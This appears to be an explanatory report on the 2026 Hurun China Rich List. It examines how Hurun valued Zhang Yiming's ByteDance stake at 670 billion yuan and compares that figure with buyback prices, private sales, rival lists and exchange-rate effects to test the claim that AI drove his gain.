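# Zhang Yiming, ByteDance and the AI fortunes of the 2026 Hurun China Rich List

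## The list, ByteDance and Zhang Yiming

The Hurun Research Institute has published the Hurun China Rich List, an annual ranking of the richest people in China, since 1999. The 28th edition appeared on 27 October 2026 with Zhang Yiming, founder of the internet company ByteDance, in first place. Hurun put his fortune at 670 billion yuan (about $100 billion), a record for China's richest person and 42.6% more than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *ByteDance's Zhang Regains Crown as China's Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026). A fortune here means Hurun's estimate of what a person or family is worth, most of it in company shares they still hold. Rupert Hoogewerf, Hurun's chairman, attributed almost all of Zhang's gain to artificial intelligence.

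### Hurun and the 2026 list

Hoogewerf, whose Chinese name is Hurun, started the list in 1999, and a private firm grew out of it. In the notes to Hurun Research's *Hurun China Rich List 2024* (2024), the firm describes itself as a research, media and investments group and reports 8 billion views for its material in 2023. A maker of baijiu, a Chinese grain spirit, sponsored the list for the fifth year running in 2024. The firm also ranks start-ups, brands, schools and philanthropists, and every March it publishes a list of the world's dollar billionaires.

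The list's definition of China has included Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan since 2021, as Barrett (2021) noted in *New list of richest people in China*. To qualify in 2026, a person needed wealth of 5 billion yuan, about $740 million, on 1 September, the snapshot date Hurun Research used for all holdings and prices.

Hurun counted 1,529 people above its wealth threshold, 6.6% more than in 2025, according to its release carried by 新浪财经 (Sina Finance) in *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！《2026胡润百富榜》重磅发布！* (2026). Their combined wealth was 32 trillion yuan, up 7%. The headcount is a record, though only at that threshold. China had 1,176 dollar billionaires, slightly fewer than the 1,185 in 2021, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

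Combined wealth on the list varies widely from year to year. It fell 10% in 2024, according to Hurun Research, and jumped 42% in 2025, when Chinese share prices rebounded, as Xu (2025) reported in *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming*. The 7% gain in 2026 was narrowly shared. Hurun counted 785 people whose wealth rose, including 263 newcomers, and 911 whose wealth fell or stayed flat, including 167 who dropped off the list. The 2025 list had 1,434 names, so nearly two-thirds of the people on it got no richer. Hoogewerf called this "a two-speed economy", with AI, chips and robotics up and consumer goods, property and traditional manufacturing down.

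Two Chinese financial outlets, 证券时报 (Securities Times) in *胡润百富榜* (2026) and 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) in *超6000亿！胡润百富榜出炉 张一鸣断层领先* (2026), between them give the whole top ten.

| Rank | Name | Fortune (billion yuan) | Main source of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zhang Yiming | 670 | ByteDance: short video, AI assistant |
| 2 | Zhong Shanshan | 410 | Nongfu Spring: bottled water |
| 3 | Zeng Yuqun (Robin Zeng) | 385 | CATL: batteries |
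| 4 | Ma Huateng (Pony Ma) | 346 | Tencent: WeChat, games |
| 5 | He Xiangjian and family | 310 | Midea: home appliances |
| 6 | Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei | 302 | Hengli: petrochemicals, shipbuilding |
| 7 | Liang Wenfeng | 280 | DeepSeek: AI models |
| 8 | Ding Lei | 275 | NetEase: games |
| 9 | Li Ka-shing and his son Victor | 253 | CK Hutchison and Cheung Kong: ports, property, retail |
| 10 | Chen Tianshi | 205 | Cambricon: AI chips |

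Zhang's lead over Zhong, 260 billion yuan, is larger than the whole fortune Hurun attributes to the Li family in ninth place. Part of that gap is due to Zhong's loss of 120 billion yuan in the year, mostly from a fall in the shares of his second company, the vaccine and diagnostics maker Wantai. Ma lost almost as much. Liang, Chen Tianshi and the Hengli couple are new to the top ten. The couple's gain of 112 billion yuan, the second largest on the list, came more from oil tankers than from AI.

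Hurun counts five of the ten as making their money from AI, semiconductors, robotics and new energy, a figure that Liu (2026) repeated in *AI fuels Chinese tech executives' climb in wealth rankings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Four of the five are Zhang, Zeng, Liang and Chen Tianshi. The fifth may be He, because Midea owns the German robot maker Kuka. What counts as an "AI fortune" depends a good deal on who classifies it, because large companies have several businesses.

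### ByteDance

Zhang founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012. Its first big product was Toutiao, a news app that used software to choose stories for each reader based on what they had opened before. The company then applied the same idea to short videos, with Douyin for mainland China and TikTok for most of the rest of the world. Both apps make most of their money from advertising and also sell goods.

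ByteDance's apps took 40% of the time people in China spent on the country's 50 biggest apps, and Tencent's took 29.1%, according to research by the bank Nomura cited by 巴九灵 (2026) in *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”*. In July 2026 total time on Douyin passed that on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, for the first time. Overseas business brings in roughly 30% of ByteDance's revenue. Political pressure forced the company to reorganise TikTok in the United States, and it now holds 19.9% of a joint venture for the app's US data security, which Hoogewerf valued at about $14 billion.

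ByteDance's AI business has two main parts. Doubao, a chatbot for the general public launched in 2023, is the most used AI assistant in China. Volcano Engine, the cloud arm, rents out computing power and sells other companies access to the models behind Doubao. ByteDance also uses AI to pick videos and place advertisements in its older apps, as it did long before it was called an AI company, so it is hard to separate the AI business from the rest of the company.

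In its August 2026 brand ranking, Hurun valued Douyin's brand at 300 billion yuan and Doubao's at 8.5 billion, according to the Shanghai government's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026). Hurun thus valued the video app's brand at about 35 times the AI app's, yet two months later it credited AI for Zhang's gain. The comparison cannot settle what investors are paying for, because a brand is only part of a business and a three-year-old brand is likely to be worth far less than that of an app half the country opens every day.

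ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange, so its value has to be estimated. Hurun's estimate for 2026 is 3.3 trillion yuan, or about $495 billion.

### Zhang's place on the lists

Zhang, 43, comes from Longyan in the south-eastern province of Fujian. He was ByteDance's chief executive until 2021, when his co-founder Liang Rubo (not known to be related to DeepSeek's Liang) succeeded him. He kept his shares, which Hurun puts at just over 20% of the company. Nearly all of his wealth is in that stake, so his rank depends on ByteDance's estimated value and on the size of the few fortunes near his.

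Zhang was second to Zhong on the 2021 China list, after his wealth tripled in a year to $52.8 billion. Barrett reported Hoogewerf's prediction at the time that he could be first by the following year, but Zhang did not reach the top until October 2024. Hurun then put his wealth at $49.3 billion, less in dollars than when he was second. He needed both his own gain and Zhong's loss to take first place. Shenzhen Daily's *ByteDance's Zhang becomes richest Chinese* (2024) puts Zhang's wealth at 350 billion yuan, up 105 billion in a year, and Zhong's at 340 billion, down from 450 billion.

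In March 2025 Zhang was also the richest Chinese person on Hurun's global list, with 435 billion yuan, according to Jing Daily's *ByteDance's Zhang Yiming tops Hurun's China rich list with $60B* (2025). By October he had 470 billion but was second again, because Zhong had risen to 530 billion. Zhang led again on the global list of March 2026, with 550 billion yuan to Zhong's 515 billion (Finet, 2026), and was far ahead on the China list of October 2026.

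Zhang has had the largest Chinese fortune on four Hurun lists since 2024, but Hurun calls October 2026 his second time as China's richest person because it counts only the China Rich List, which he led in 2024 and 2026. The global list is a separate ranking with its own snapshot date, which was 15 January for the 2026 edition, according to Hurun Research. Zhong has led the China list four times, a record he shares with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Hurun also keeps a tally of "Number Ones", which counts each person once and includes three people who were richest only in the middle of a year. Zhang became the 18th name on that tally in 2024, and it still stood at 18 in October 2026.

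The January snapshot also shows that, of the 200 billion yuan Zhang added between the 2025 and 2026 China lists, 80 billion came by mid-January and 120 billion came later. This split assumes that Hurun valued ByteDance the same way on both lists. Forbes, which publishes the best-known rival ranking, also had Zhang first in January 2026, but with $69.3 billion and only just ahead of Zhong, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* (2026). Hurun had the same order that month but put Zhang's fortune at $79 billion, some $10 billion higher.

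Zhang's fortune rose by the widely quoted 43% in yuan, but by about 52% in dollars, from $65.9 billion in Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2025* (2025) to about $100 billion. The difference is due to the yuan strengthening over that period, not to AI.

### What Hoogewerf claimed

Hoogewerf made two claims about AI when he released the list. The first, in the English statement that the Associated Press quoted, was that Zhang had $100 billion, up 43%, "almost all of it on the back of AI". "It" probably refers to the gain, though it could strictly mean the whole $100 billion. Zhang already had 350 billion yuan in October 2024, when Hoogewerf wrote of that year's list, "There are no significant AI entrepreneurs on the list yet."

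The Chinese release, as 新浪财经 printed it, is milder than the English one. In it, "almost all" describes how much of Zhang's wealth comes from ByteDance, which nobody disputes. Hoogewerf said that progress in the AI business had led the market to reassess the company and had pushed up its valuation. That makes AI a cause of the gain but does not specify how much of the gain it caused. The stronger English claim is the one worth testing, but Hurun did not make that claim in the Chinese release.

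Hurun's explanation has also changed. In 2024 it attributed Zhang's rise to ByteDance's revenue, up 30% to $110 billion, and to TikTok's growing audience in America. In 2025, when Zhang gained 120 billion yuan, Hurun cited AI, as it did again in 2026. ByteDance's business may have changed that quickly, or the story investors tell about it may have changed faster than the business did.

Hoogewerf's second claim, about the whole list, was that "AI is the biggest single wealth engine on this list." He added that 160 people, one in ten, now make their money from it. By headcount, industrial products is a larger group, with 18.5% of the names, and 证券时报 reported that it also has the largest share of the wealth. In the Chinese wording, AI is the biggest engine of wealth *growth*, so the claim must be about who gained the most money during the year. A headcount does little to support that.

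There are several ways to check the first claim. ByteDance regularly offers to buy back shares from staff and investors at a stated price, and investors sometimes sell shares to each other, so Hurun's 3.3 trillion yuan can be compared with real transactions. The company's revenue and profit show how much of the increase ordinary growth could explain. Any further increase is a re-rating, meaning investors will pay more for the same sales or earnings because they expect more from the future. A re-rating would fit Hoogewerf's account but wouldn't prove it, since a settlement of TikTok's position in America could also have raised the price. Figures for Doubao's users and Volcano Engine's sales help to tell those explanations apart.

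Share prices are the best evidence for the second claim, because many of the AI and chip companies are now publicly traded and their founders' gains and losses are visible daily. Official statistics on consumer spending, property and industry show whether the two speeds on the list also appear in the wider economy. Economists' studies of rich lists as a source of data give some idea of how large the errors in such wealth estimates tend to be.

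## How Hurun arrives at 670 billion yuan

Hurun estimates Zhang's fortune essentially by multiplying the value of ByteDance by the share he owns. The result and its apparent growth rate also depend on the date, currency and comparable companies Hurun chooses.

### Whom Hurun counts, and when

The 2026 list values fortunes as of 1 September, eight weeks before publication. Hurun has changed this date over the years. In 2019 it was 15 August, according to Hurun Research Institute's *LEXUS* (2019), a release named after that year's sponsor.

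For listed companies, Hurun multiplies a person's shares by the market price on the snapshot date, so a difference of a few weeks can change the result a great deal. 新浪财经 reported that Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, was briefly worth more than 130 billion yuan after the company floated in August 2026. By the snapshot date, his fortune had fallen to 69.5 billion yuan.

The cut-off has also changed, from 2 billion yuan in 2019 to 5 billion in 2026. In 2019, 1,819 people cleared it, 290 more than the "record" 1,529 in 2026.

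The main list combines the wealth of couples and families into single entries, which raises the rank of some of the others in the top ten. Zhang's entry counts only his own wealth. If Hurun split the Hengli couple's 302 billion yuan equally, neither half would be large enough for tenth place. Hurun Research separates out a woman's own wealth, where it can, only for a ranking of the richest women that it published a day after the main list.

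Hurun cross-checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, according to AP's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reclaims top spot in China's rich list*. But it admits that it may miss or undervalue owners whose holdings are hard to identify, as EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun's 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026) noted. In an older BBC interview, reproduced on the China Speakers Bureau's blog, Hoogewerf compared the list to the tip of an iceberg and accepted that it missed at least half of the truly wealthy.

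Hidden holdings are a serious problem for any claim about Chinese wealth as a whole. They matter much less for Zhang, because it is widely known what he owns and roughly how much of it, but his holdings are hard to price.

### Valuing a company with no share price

According to EconoTimes, Hurun valued unlisted companies for the 2026 list using the price-to-earnings ratios of similar listed ones. This ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. If listed firms in an industry trade at 20 times profit, an unlisted firm that earns 10 billion yuan a year would be valued at 200 billion. Hurun Research said it used a similar method for its 2023 ranking of China's most valuable private-sector companies, comparing unlisted firms with listed ones of similar size in the same industry.

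ByteDance has few peers of similar size. The obvious one is Tencent, which also depends on Chinese screen time and which Hoogewerf valued at 3.2 trillion yuan, just below ByteDance. But Tencent had a poor year, and Ma Huateng's fortune, most of it in Tencent shares, fell by about a quarter between the two lists. The wider market doesn't explain much of Zhang's gain either. In the year to 1 September, the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong fell 1%, Shanghai's main index rose 2.7% and Shenzhen's rose 8%. Only the American Nasdaq had a strong year, rising 21%, which is half of Zhang's percentage gain.

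So a Tencent-style multiple could have raised ByteDance's value by about 40% only if ByteDance's profit had grown a great deal. Alternatively, Hurun may have started comparing ByteDance with AI companies instead of internet companies, which would mean a higher multiple and a higher valuation even if the business hadn't changed. In that case, the increase "on the back of AI" would be partly due to Hurun's change of comparison.

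In the Chinese release, Hoogewerf credited "the market" with reassessing ByteDance, which sounds more like the prices investors pay each other for its shares than a ratio taken from listed firms. Hurun may well use both, and it is unclear which produced the 3.3 trillion yuan figure. Share prices would be more direct evidence of what investors think of ByteDance, because the ratio mostly reflects their view of other companies.

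Hurun does not always count unlisted shares. When it ranked former employees of the consumer-goods company P&G in November 2026, it counted only listed shares that anyone could verify. That rule would exclude nearly all of Zhang's 670 billion yuan.

Hurun also uses judgement when deciding whose wealth to value. It left DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng off the 2025 list because he had said he would not commercialise the company.

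### From 3.3 trillion to 670 billion

Hurun gives Zhang's stake only as "20%-plus". Dividing his 670 billion yuan by ByteDance's 3.3 trillion valuation gives 20.3%, assuming he owns nothing else of note. A stake of exactly 20% would be worth 660 billion, leaving 10 billion for all his other assets, give or take some rounding.

Webull's *The 2025 New Wealth Creation List is released*, a translated account of a rival Chinese ranking, gives a slightly higher figure for the stake. It reports that ByteDance has disclosed that Zhang holds 21%, employees another 21% and institutions 58%. At a valuation of 3.3 trillion yuan, 21% would be worth 693 billion, or 23 billion more than Hurun's total for him. His share may have shrunk as the company issued new stock, or Hurun may have lowered its estimate slightly to be cautious.

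The table shows how the result changes with each input. These are calculations from Hurun's method, not estimates that Hurun published.

| Zhang's stake | ByteDance at 3.0 trillion yuan | At 3.3 trillion | At 3.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 billion | 660 billion | 720 billion |
| 20.3% | 609 billion | 670 billion | 731 billion |
| 21% | 630 billion | 693 billion | 756 billion |

A 1% stake in ByteDance is worth 33 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion), more than six times the list's cutoff. Each 100 billion yuan added to the company's valuation adds about 20 billion to Zhang's fortune. Nearly all the uncertainty in his fortune comes from the valuation, which could easily be off by several hundred billion yuan, while serious estimates of his stake differ by no more than a percentage point.

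Zhang would still rank first if Hurun's valuation of ByteDance were somewhat too high. His fortune would fall to Zhong's 410 billion yuan only if the company were worth about 2 trillion yuan, 39% less than Hurun's figure.

The 43% gain is far more sensitive to valuation errors. If Hurun's 2025 figure of 470 billion yuan was correct but its 2026 valuation is 10% too high, Zhang would have 603 billion yuan and his gain would be 28%. If the valuation is 10% too low, the gain would be 57%. An error in the 2025 figure would have a similar effect. If Hurun was slow to raise its valuation that year, some of the growth it reported in 2026 would have happened the year before.

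The same arithmetic gives a rough history of Hurun's valuation of ByteDance. If Zhang's stake was 20.3% throughout, his 470 billion yuan in September 2025 implies a valuation of about 2.3 trillion, and his 550 billion in January 2026 implies 2.7 trillion. Hurun therefore raised its valuation by nearly a trillion yuan in twelve months. The prices investors paid for the shares over the same months are the natural check on these figures.

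### Yuan and dollars

Reports of the 2026 list gave Zhang's fortune as $99.7 billion, $100 billion and $100.5 billion, all from converting or rounding the same estimate of 670 billion yuan. The growth rate is more likely to mislead. EconoTimes noted that Hurun calculates yearly changes in yuan, but the Hurun statement that AP reported paired a dollar sum with the yuan percentage ($100 billion, up 43%). Working backwards from those figures gives $70 billion for 2025, which ignores any change in the exchange rate.

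Zhang's 470 billion yuan in 2025 was worth about $66 billion at 7.12 yuan to the dollar, the rate Yicai Global (2025) used to convert Zhong's 530 billion yuan to $74.4 billion. By September 2026 the dollar had fallen to about 6.72 yuan. The dollar value of Hurun's 5 billion yuan entry threshold rose accordingly, from $700 million in the Hurun Research Institute summary for 2025 to $740 million a year later.

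| | 2025 list | 2026 list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's fortune, billion yuan | 470 | 670 | +43% |
| Yuan per dollar | 7.12 | 6.72 | −6% |
| Zhang's fortune, billion dollars | 66.0 | 99.7 | +51% |
| People with at least 5 billion yuan | 1,434 | 1,529 | +6.6% |
| People with at least 10 billion yuan | 750 | 819 | +9% |
| Dollar billionaires | 1,021 | 1,176 | +15% |

Zhang's fortune grew 52% in dollars if the 2026 figure is rounded up to $100 billion. At the 2025 exchange rate, he would have gained about $28 billion. The stronger yuan added about $6 billion more.

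The size of the increase that AI might explain depends on whether investors value ByteDance in yuan or dollars. If they use yuan, as they might because roughly 70% of its revenue comes from China, 43% is the right figure and the rest of the dollar gain is just conversion. But if they agree on a price in dollars, as foreign funds might, the company became about 50% more expensive to them, and the yuan's rise made Zhang's gain look smaller on a Chinese list. The exchange rate also made losses smaller in dollars, with Zhong's fortune falling 23% in yuan but about 18% in dollars.

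The exchange rate had a larger effect on the number of dollar billionaires. A person needed 7.12 billion yuan to be one in 2025, but only 6.72 billion in 2026. Someone whose fortune stayed at 6.9 billion yuan would therefore have become a dollar billionaire in 2026.

Hurun's counts give a rough estimate of how many people the exchange rate affected. In 2026 there were 1,176 people above 6.72 billion yuan and 819 above 10 billion. Fortunes usually thin out along a smooth curve (a Pareto distribution), and a curve through those two points puts about 60 people between 6.72 and 7.12 billion. Without them, the number of dollar billionaires would have risen by about 95, or 9%, rather than 155, which matches the growth in the group with 10 billion yuan or more. The exchange rate therefore explains perhaps two-fifths of the new dollar billionaires. The remaining gap between 9% and 6.6% exists because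 the upper part of the list grew faster than the bottom.

A falling yuan can also shrink fortunes measured in dollars. China lost 229 dollar billionaires on Hurun's 2023 global list, and The Star's *China's billionaire population drops* (2023) listed the falling yuan among the causes, along with falling share prices and a weak economy.

### Forbes, Bloomberg and a Chinese rival

Other compilers face the same problem and reach different answers. The New Wealth list, as reported by Webull, valued Zhang's ByteDance shares at 481.57 billion yuan in 2025. If he holds 21% of the company, that implies a total value of 2.29 trillion yuan, almost the same as Hurun's September 2025 figure implies.

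Yet New Wealth ranked Zhang first, 120 billion yuan ahead of Zhong, while Hurun put him 60 billion behind. The two lists disagreed about Zhong's wealth. Most of it is in listed shares, whose prices are hard to dispute, so the lists probably valued them on different dates.

Agreement on ByteDance's value is fairly recent. The New Wealth list gave Zhang 12 billion yuan in 2018, when he first appeared on it. Hurun's 2019 release put his wealth at $13.5 billion, up 46%, so Hurun's 2018 figure was above 60 billion yuan, more than five times New Wealth's. Different valuation dates may explain part of the gap, since ByteDance was growing very fast, but hardly all of it.

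Forbes, Bloomberg and Hurun all ranked Zhang as the richest person in China in the spring of 2025, according to Dao Insights' *TikTok Douyin founder Zhang Yiming becomes richest person in China* (2025). Forbes put his fortune at $65.5 billion, while Hurun's global list, published that March, put it at about $60 billion.

By January 2026, Forbes's estimate had gone from above Hurun's to some $10 billion below it. Hurun's figure had risen 32% in a year, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026*. Forbes's $69.3 billion and Hurun's $100 billion, which are sometimes compared, are not directly comparable because Hurun's figure is nearly eight months more recent.

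At a stake of 20.3%, Forbes's figure implies that ByteDance is worth about $340 billion, and Hurun's implies about $390 billion. A disagreement over the stake can't explain the January gap, because at Hurun's valuation Forbes would have had to put Zhang's share below 18% to reach its figure.

Timing explains Forbes's lower estimate better than a discount for shares that are hard to sell. An unlisted company's value changes on a rich list only when the compiler revises it, and Hurun seems to have raised its valuation of ByteDance sooner than Forbes did. A 12% discount could also produce the gap, but if Forbes regularly applied one, its estimate should have been lower than Hurun's in 2025 too, and it was higher.

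This has a large effect on how much Zhang's wealth appears to have grown. Between early 2025 and January 2026, it rose 32% according to Hurun and 6% according to Forbes. On the Forbes figures, there was hardly any gain by then that could be attributed to AI.

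## What buyers have paid for ByteDance shares

In 2026 ByteDance's offers to buy back its own shares valued the company at about $400 billion, while press reports said sales between investors valued it at $550 billion to $600 billion. Hurun's estimate of about $495 billion falls in between. The size of Zhang's gain depends heavily on which price is the right one to use and on whether Hurun used the same kind of price in both years.

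### ByteDance's own offers

In August 2025 ByteDance was preparing to buy shares from current employees at $200.41 each, according to the Reuters story *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). About six months earlier it had offered $189.90, which valued the company at roughly $315 billion. Reuters's sources attributed the increase to revenue growth and did not mention AI.

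A year later the price was $241.35. That figure was circulating in early September 2026, and ByteDance confirmed it in a letter to all staff on 13 October, as 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) reported in *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026). In November the company offered outside investors the same price. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported the offer, based on a letter to shareholders in which ByteDance proposed to buy up to $6 billion of stock.

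The price per share rose 20%, from $200.41 to $241.35. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.65 billion shares, so the share count has hardly changed and the share price is a fair guide to the value of the whole company. At $241.35 a share, the $6 billion would buy about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the total.

ByteDance limits how much staff can sell back. Under the October rules, they may offer half of each batch of options from their hiring package once it vests (becomes theirs to use), and a further 10% of the batch for each full year after that. They may sell back all the vested options from performance awards granted before 2026, but only 55% at first from later ones. Former employees can also take part, and those who left recently in a reorganisation get the full price.

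### Private sales

Investors have often got higher prices by selling to one another than through ByteDance's buybacks. In November 2025 Bank of China Group Investment, an early backer, auctioned a block of shares initially priced at roughly $200 million, valuing the company at $360 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). Capital Today, a Chinese venture firm, outbid several rivals at a valuation of $480 billion, a third above the starting valuation and 45% above that autumn's buyback.

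In February 2026, General Atlantic, a New York investment firm, was selling part of its stake at a higher valuation of $550 billion, according to Zawya's *ByteDance valued at $550bln in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*, another Reuters story. The firm had first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion, and some of its funds were nearing the end of their terms and due to return money to their backers. It also used the $550 billion valuation for the holding in its own books. Its chief executive, Bill Ford, sits on ByteDance's board, so General Atlantic presumably knows the company's finances better than most sellers do. But as a seller, it had an interest in a high price, and Reuters could not establish how many shares were involved.

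KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* places the sale in a series of private valuations that rose from $400 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $500 billion in December. By April 2026 the valuation was roughly $600 billion, according to *A major private-market liquidity story without an IPO*, a private-markets newsletter from Augment. The newsletter also mentioned informal quotes of about $900 billion in June, with little trading behind them. According to 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a commentary on a Chinese business site, Nikkei Asia reported in June that private valuations had passed $600 billion and that some bankers said $1 trillion was entirely possible.

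Some private prices were lower. Ramaswamy and Yang, in *Why ByteDance's Stock Should Rise After TikTok Deal Closes*, put the company at about $330 billion on the secondary market in early 2026, using figures from the data firm Caplight. They noted that Chinese investors had paid more. In January the venture firm HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, was raising a continuation fund, a new fund that buys assets from a firm's older ones, to take over some of its ByteDance shares. HSG valued the company at between $350 billion and $370 billion, according to Zawya. Well-informed investors therefore valued ByteDance within a few weeks of each other at prices as much as two-thirds apart.

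Large funds have also had to estimate what their ByteDance shares are worth. SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price all valued the company at more than $400 billion in 2025, according to The Standard's *TikTok owner ByteDance is tech darling again with US400 billion plus valuation*. These estimates, known as marks, aren't prices anyone paid, but they show that the gap between the buyback price and outsiders' valuations already existed in 2025.

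### Why the prices differ

ByteDance sets the price it pays in a buyback, so it has a reason to keep that price low. If the company were really worth $550 billion, its $6 billion would buy shares worth $8.25 billion, and the shareholders who didn't sell would gain the difference, including nearly half a billion dollars for Zhang. But options are a large part of what ByteDance offers staff, so setting the price too low could lead them to leave for rivals.

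钛媒体 argues that ByteDance deliberately chose a cautious price to limit shareholders' expectations while AI spending cuts into its profits. It attributes the higher private prices to scarcity and buyers' fear of missing out. The shares are scarce, but ByteDance's motive is the commentator's guess. An offer that changes only occasionally would lag behind a rising market even if the company had no strategy.

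Private sales have the opposite bias. The most optimistic bidder wins an auction, and Capital Today's block was only about 0.06% of ByteDance, so one keen buyer was enough to set the price. Zhang's stake is about 365 times as large, and buyers might not pay as much per share for it. The same objection applies, less strongly, to fortunes held in listed companies, since no founder could sell a fifth of a giant company at the previous day's closing price. Hurun still values those fortunes at market prices.

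The November buyback may show how many investors can get the higher prices. A shareholder who can sell at a $550 billion valuation has no reason to sell to ByteDance at $400 billion. If investors offer ByteDance far more than $6 billion of stock, the high private prices are probably available only for small blocks.

### The delayed listing

A stock-market listing would give ByteDance a daily share price that Hurun could look up. The company had until December 2026 to go public or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes. In its November letter, it proposed moving that deadline to 11 December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026).

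The extension matters far more to ByteDance's finances than the buyback does. Institutions hold 58% of the company, according to Webull, a stake worth $232 billion at a $400 billion valuation. If they had been able to sell their shares back to ByteDance at that price, and had sold only a tenth of them, the company would have needed $23 billion, nearly four times what it is now offering to spend.

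ByteDance's board agreed in early May to postpone a listing, according to ChainCatcher's *ByteDance postpones IPO plans, with off-market gray market valuation approaching $1 trillion* (2026). Zhang reportedly believed that the valuation could rise further and that listing now would give too much of the gain to latecomers who had taken no risk. Liang Rubo told staff that a listing was "not on the table at this time", according to Augment, which cited Nikkei Asia. ByteDance also doesn't urgently need the cash, as Hu argued in *TikTok is ByteDance's global operation*, and it could start by listing some of its smaller businesses.

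The new deadline also fits the company's AI plans. Zhang has told staff that ByteDance can't match the best AI models before 2029 or 2030, according to 钛媒体. Outside shareholders would be waiting until around the time he expects the AI spending to have produced competitive models.

Waiting that long makes a share worth less today, which helps to explain how $400 billion and $600 billion can both be reasonable valuations. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year and expects ByteDance to list at $600 billion in December 2030. That investor would buy shares in November 2026 only at a valuation of about $410 billion or less, which is close to the buyback price. An investor who bought at $600 billion in April 2026 and wants the same return needs ByteDance to be worth about $940 billion by December 2030. People who paid the high prices must expect either that ByteDance will be worth much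 more by then or that they can sell sooner.

### Zhang's fortune at each price

Each fortune in the table is the valuation multiplied by 20.3%, the stake implied by Hurun's 2026 figures. Hurun's estimate is the only one of these fortunes that a rich list has published.

| Date | Price | ByteDance (billion dollars) | Zhang's stake (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Staff buyback at $189.90 | 315 | 64 |
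| April–June 2025 | Private valuation | 400 | 81 |
| Autumn 2025 | Staff buyback at $200.41 | 330 | 67 |
| November 2025 | Capital Today's purchase | 480 | 97 |
| January 2026 | HSG's continuation fund | 350–370 | 71–75 |
| February 2026 | General Atlantic's sale | 550 | 112 |
| April 2026 | Private valuation | 600 | 122 |
| September 2026 | Hurun's estimate | 495 | 100 |
| October–November 2026 | Buybacks at $241.35 | 400 | 81 |

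At the exchange rate on Hurun's snapshot date, $81 billion is about 546 billion yuan and $112 billion is about 750 billion. Zhang comes first on the 2026 list at every price in the table.

The choice of share price decided who came first on the 2025 list. At the buyback price, Zhang had about 477 billion yuan, less than Zhong's 530 billion. At the $400 billion valuation that private investors and several large funds were already using, he would have had about 578 billion and led the list. He would then have kept the title he won in 2024, and his first place in 2026 would not have been a return to the top.

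### Testing the 43%

Hurun's valuation of ByteDance in 2025 was close to the company's own, whichever estimate of Zhang's stake is right. Caproasia reports that Hurun put his wealth at $65.9 billion that year. If he held 20.3% of the company, that implies a valuation of $325 billion, within 2% of the $330 billion at which ByteDance was buying back shares that autumn. If he held 21%, it implies $314 billion, almost exactly the valuation in the previous buyback.

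Hurun's 2026 valuation was about 24% above the company's price of $241.35. Timing can't explain the difference, since that price was circulating within days of the 1 September snapshot. Hurun seems to have given more weight to private deals than it had a year earlier. Its global list of January 2026 had already suggested this, implying a valuation of about $390 billion, between the $330 billion buyback and Capital Today's $480 billion. Its September estimate was again near the midpoint, this time between $400 billion and $600 billion. Hurun may be averaging the buyback and private-deal valuations, or it may be using a ratio from listed companies that happens to give a similar result.

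Like-for-like comparisons give a range of answers. The yuan figures below use 7.12 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and 6.72 for 2026, the rates for Hurun's two lists.

| Prices compared | ByteDance, billion dollars | Change in dollars | Change in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback, autumn 2025 to October 2026 | 330 to 400 | +21% | +14% |
| Private, second quarter of 2025 to February 2026 | 400 to 550 | +38% | +30% |
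| Private, second quarter of 2025 to April 2026 | 400 to 600 | +50% | +42% |
| Private, November 2025 to April 2026 | 480 to 600 | +25% | +18% |
| Hurun, September 2025 to September 2026 | 325 to 495 | +52% | +43% |

Measured by ByteDance's buyback price alone, Zhang's fortune grew by 14% in yuan, a third of the rate Hurun reported. At that rate, his 470 billion yuan would have grown by about 67 billion. The other 130 billion or so of Hurun's increase comes from Hurun valuing ByteDance well above the buyback price in 2026, which it had not done in 2025.

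There is a good case for using private prices instead, because the buyers were risking their own money and could have declined to buy, while ByteDance alone decides what it will offer. Private sales are also the closest thing to the "market" that Hoogewerf said had reassessed the company. Between the spring of 2025 and April 2026, private prices rose by 42% in yuan, almost the same as Hurun's 43%.

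That match is partly luck. To measure the rise in private prices, Hurun would have had to start from a private price. At $400 billion, Zhang would already have had 578 billion yuan in 2025, and his 670 billion in 2026 would be a gain of only 16%. The match also depends on which deals are compared, because private prices rose by only 18% from November 2025. Private buyers probably raised their valuation of ByteDance by more than the company raised its own, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 43%.

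Hurun may have been catching up with the market for more than a year. Its 2024 estimate of $49.3 billion for Zhang implies a company worth about $243 billion, if his stake was the same. That is below the $275 billion that The Standard gives as the low point for ByteDance's shares, in July 2022. Starting from so low a figure, Hurun's estimates would rise sharply as they caught up, even in years when investors' valuations changed much less.

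证券时报 reported that Zhang's fortune had grown further between the snapshot and the list's publication, as AI wealth in general increased. ByteDance's buyback price, however, was $241.35 in both early September and November. In yuan it fell slightly, because the dollar had weakened to about 6.65 yuan by the end of November, based on the conversion in *China's A-share buybacks hit record high as policy support lifts market confidence* (Chen and Chi, 2026). At that rate, Zhang's stake at the buyback price was worth about 540 billion yuan.

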